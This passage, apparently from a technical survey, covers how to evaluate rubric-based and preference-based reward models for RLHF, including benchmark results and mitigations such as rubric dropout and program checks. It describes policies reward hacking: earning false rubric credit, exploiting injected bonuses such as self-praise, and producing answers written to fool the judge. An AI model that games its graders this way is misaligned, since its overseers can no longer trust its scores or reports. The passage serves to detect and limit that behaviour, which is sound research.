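| The hybrid's policy wins on critical prompts and loses little on routine ones | Accept the hybrid |
| Both hybrids beat preferences only by about the same amount | Keep the rubric grades, but choose examples at random |
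| Rubrics only does as well in both groups | Drop the comparisons |
| The hybrid reward model is more accurate, but its policy is no better | Don't train with it, but consider it for choosing among finished answers |
| The hybrid does no better than preferences only | Reject it and buy more comparisons |

The developer has to decide what counts as "little" before seeing the results. Even if two policies are equally good on routine prompts, it takes about 1,070 prompts to rule out a win rate below 47%.

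### What RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench measure

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench take much less compute to run because they need no policy training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the reward model on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest, so random guessing would score 25%.

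The ties category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model detects small errors and is unaffected by style. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so that a reward model couldn't pick the right one based on differences in ability between the models that wrote them. In one wrong answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. One reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

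Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine results per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the right answer's style is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong answer's style is more elaborate. A large gap between easy and hard accuracy is a sign that the model relies on style.

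Scores have risen quickly since 2024. The table includes results from *Skill-RM* (2026), which describes an LLM judge that follows a packaged evaluation procedure, and from a September 2026 overview in *Patterning in Practice* (2026):

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B (2024) | 73.1 | 70.1 | 46.6 |
| OpenRubrics, 8B, five votes | 67.3 | 80.6 | – |
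| Skywork V2, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| Skywork V2, 8B, trained on 40 million pairs | – | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | – |

RM-Bench has little room left to separate the best models. On RewardBench 2, Skywork V2 scores lowest on precise instructions, at 66.3%, compared with 96.7% on safety. But the safety questions are about whether a model should refuse or comply, so the safety score doesn't show whether Skywork V2 would detect a wrong dose.

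RewardBench 2 scores from different papers often aren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' test with four answers and 90.1% in a version with two. Lower scores are expected with four answers, since a judge that gets 90% of pairs right would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also leaves out the ties category.

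### How well benchmark scores predict the policy

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Liu and colleagues reported that policy performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores, but they had only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

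RewardBench 2 gives clearer evidence because Malik and colleagues tested many more models. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

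Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when used to train a policy, because they were built from a different starting model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. A developer comparing four reward models should therefore build all of them from the policy's starting model.

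A reward model can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning, as RM-NLHF's developers found. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Measured reward rose for both policies, but one kept improving while the other collapsed. On HelpSteer3, the collapsed policy's reward model gave flawed reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for the other model.

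Evidence from two reward models isn't enough to show that the reasons caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, which may explain why it has the lowest error rate in the study. But checking reasons takes little work if the hybrid writes critiques. An expert can read 100 critiques that reached correct verdicts and count how many miss the decisive fault.

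Tests closer to the intended use may better predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track policy quality more closely than those of other benchmarks. For a hybrid, results on the 1,000 held-out pairs should carry more weight than either public score.

### What policies learn to exploit

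Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o mini, and in others it was the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, three frontier models graded the answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

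A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met for the first time since the last check. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the three models on 82.9% of medical criteria. Training then favours answers that the judge wrongly credits, so they become more common. An accuracy test on the starting policy's answers will therefore understate how often the judge errs later in training.

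The false credits were of three kinds, each making up roughly a third. The warfarin question can illustrate them:

- The answer meets only part of a criterion. It names paracetamol without the maximum dose that the criterion also requires.
- The judge credits something the answer only implies. "Ask a pharmacist first" passes as a warning about bleeding.
- The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim. A remark that ibuprofen can upset the stomach passes as the same warning.

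The proportions were almost the same for both judges, so the stronger one made fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

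The answers had become much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something. The warfarin rubric in the first section is less lopsided, with 31% of its weight on not recommending ibuprofen. The evidence is correlational, comes from one training run per setting, and relies on LLM judges throughout. The judges' usual preference for long answers can't explain the result, though, because here they preferred the shorter ones.

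Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploitation with a known cause by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a rigid format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following prompts, exploitation began around step 116 for particular words and step 478 for self-praise. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread fastest.

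The self-praise policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. It scored slightly higher than the other policy, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general chat test scored by an LLM judge. A developer who tracks only a general chat score could miss this kind of reward hacking.

### Detecting and limiting reward hacking

The most direct check is to have a stronger judge grade the policy's answers during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps on questions outside the training data. On medical questions, GPT-4o mini's score kept rising and reached 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The warning sign is that the scores start moving in opposite directions, since the size of the gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per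 token, so it's better suited to occasional checks than to scoring every answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without it. The gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria, and levels off at about the point where further training stops helping. This signal closely tracked the frontier models' rubric scores. It doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, so people still need to compare answers without seeing the rubric.

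To limit exploitation, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy, at their peak and on average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
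|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and hardly changed the peak. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, if the developer had a judge strong enough to find the peak. Leaving out groups of similar criteria helped more than leaving out single ones. In a hybrid design, hard requirements should always stay in, because a training step without them could reward a dangerous answer.

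Training with a stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. Developers can also look for weaknesses before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this by simulating how a policy would exploit each rubric and then repairing the rubric.

### Robust Rubric Rewards

Another remedy is to let a program check whatever it can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply this to questions about images. Their method, RLR³, works as follows:

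1. Language models write a rubric for each question. They mark each criterion as essential or additional, and note whether a program can check it.
2. For a criterion that a program can check, an LLM extracts the relevant value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The LLM doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
3. For other criteria, an LLM judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1, using a written reference.
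4. The LLM never sees the image in either case. Otherwise, it might solve the problem itself and credit the answer with a result it doesn't contain.
5. The system stretches each criterion's scores across the answers to a question, so that small differences count. If every answer fails a criterion, none can score above 0.5 on it.
6. An answer scores zero overall if it fails an essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two.

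In the medicines project, an LLM could extract the daily dose from an answer, and a program could compare it with the permitted maximum.

The researchers compared RLR³ with reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer. The policy averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. Across three training datasets, checking only the final answer raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. On many benchmarks, the policy also kept improving for longer with RLR³. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates both sets of scores. RLR³ changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the program checks contributed.

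A separate audit tested the checking on its own. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary answers, then wrote 1,000 bad answers and counted how often the system gave undeserved credit. The table shows the three most revealing kinds:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False credit: no final answer | False credit: plausible but wrong | False credit: written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
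| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| LLM sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| LLM sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The setups score almost the same on ordinary answers, with the one without a program check slightly ahead. The differences appear only on the bad answers, which a policy could learn to write. A developer should test the hybrid's judge in the same way, with answers that mention the right facts but never give advice, or that only claim to meet every criterion. Even the full method credited 18% of the answers written to fool it, so people still need to read the policy's answers when program checks are used.

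### Symptoms, causes and checks

A hybrid can fail in more ways than a single reward model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. In the table, "observed" means researchers have seen the fault in rubric-based training, and "inferred" means the fault follows from the hybrid design but no known experiment has shown it.

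| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores jump where the grading method changes | The rubric and preference scales don't match | Score the same answers with both methods | Inferred |
| Answers meet more listed criteria, but people like them less overall | The rubric omits important faults, or the judge gives false credit | Have people compare answers without the rubric, and a stronger judge regrade them with it | Observed |
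| Answers get longer | Most criteria reward adding content, or the preference labels favour length | Measure the rubric weight on faults to avoid, and compare answers of equal length | Observed |
| The share of uncertain cases rises | The policy is writing answers unlike the reward model's training data | Track the share on a fixed set of prompts, and have people label the new uncertain cases | Inferred |
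| Scores are high in categories that never get a rubric | The preference model has a fault that the selection rule misses | Grade a random sample from those categories by rubric | Inferred |

To look for a jump in scores between the two methods, the developer has to score the same answers, perhaps 200 of them, both ways. Comparing the average for rubric-graded answers with the average for the rest won't work, because the two groups contain different answers. Suppose the rubric judge's converted scores are 0.6 higher on average. If the system chooses the judge separately for each answer, the policy can gain 0.6 by writing unfamiliar answers that go to the rubric judge. If every answer to a prompt goes to the same judge, the extra 0.6 cancels out under GRPO.

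The share of uncertain cases can rise without any fault, because an improving policy also writes unfamiliar answers. If people prefer the new answers to the old ones, the reward model only needs fresh labels, much as MetaRM needed updates during training. If they don't, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint.

It is hardest to tell when scores are high in ungraded categories, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between categories. The developer should instead measure how much each category's scores have risen since training began, using the same prompts each time, and start rubric grading with the category whose scores have risen most. For recipes, this could reveal that the policy has learned to write appealing instructions for storing garlic in oil at room temperature, which can cause botulism.
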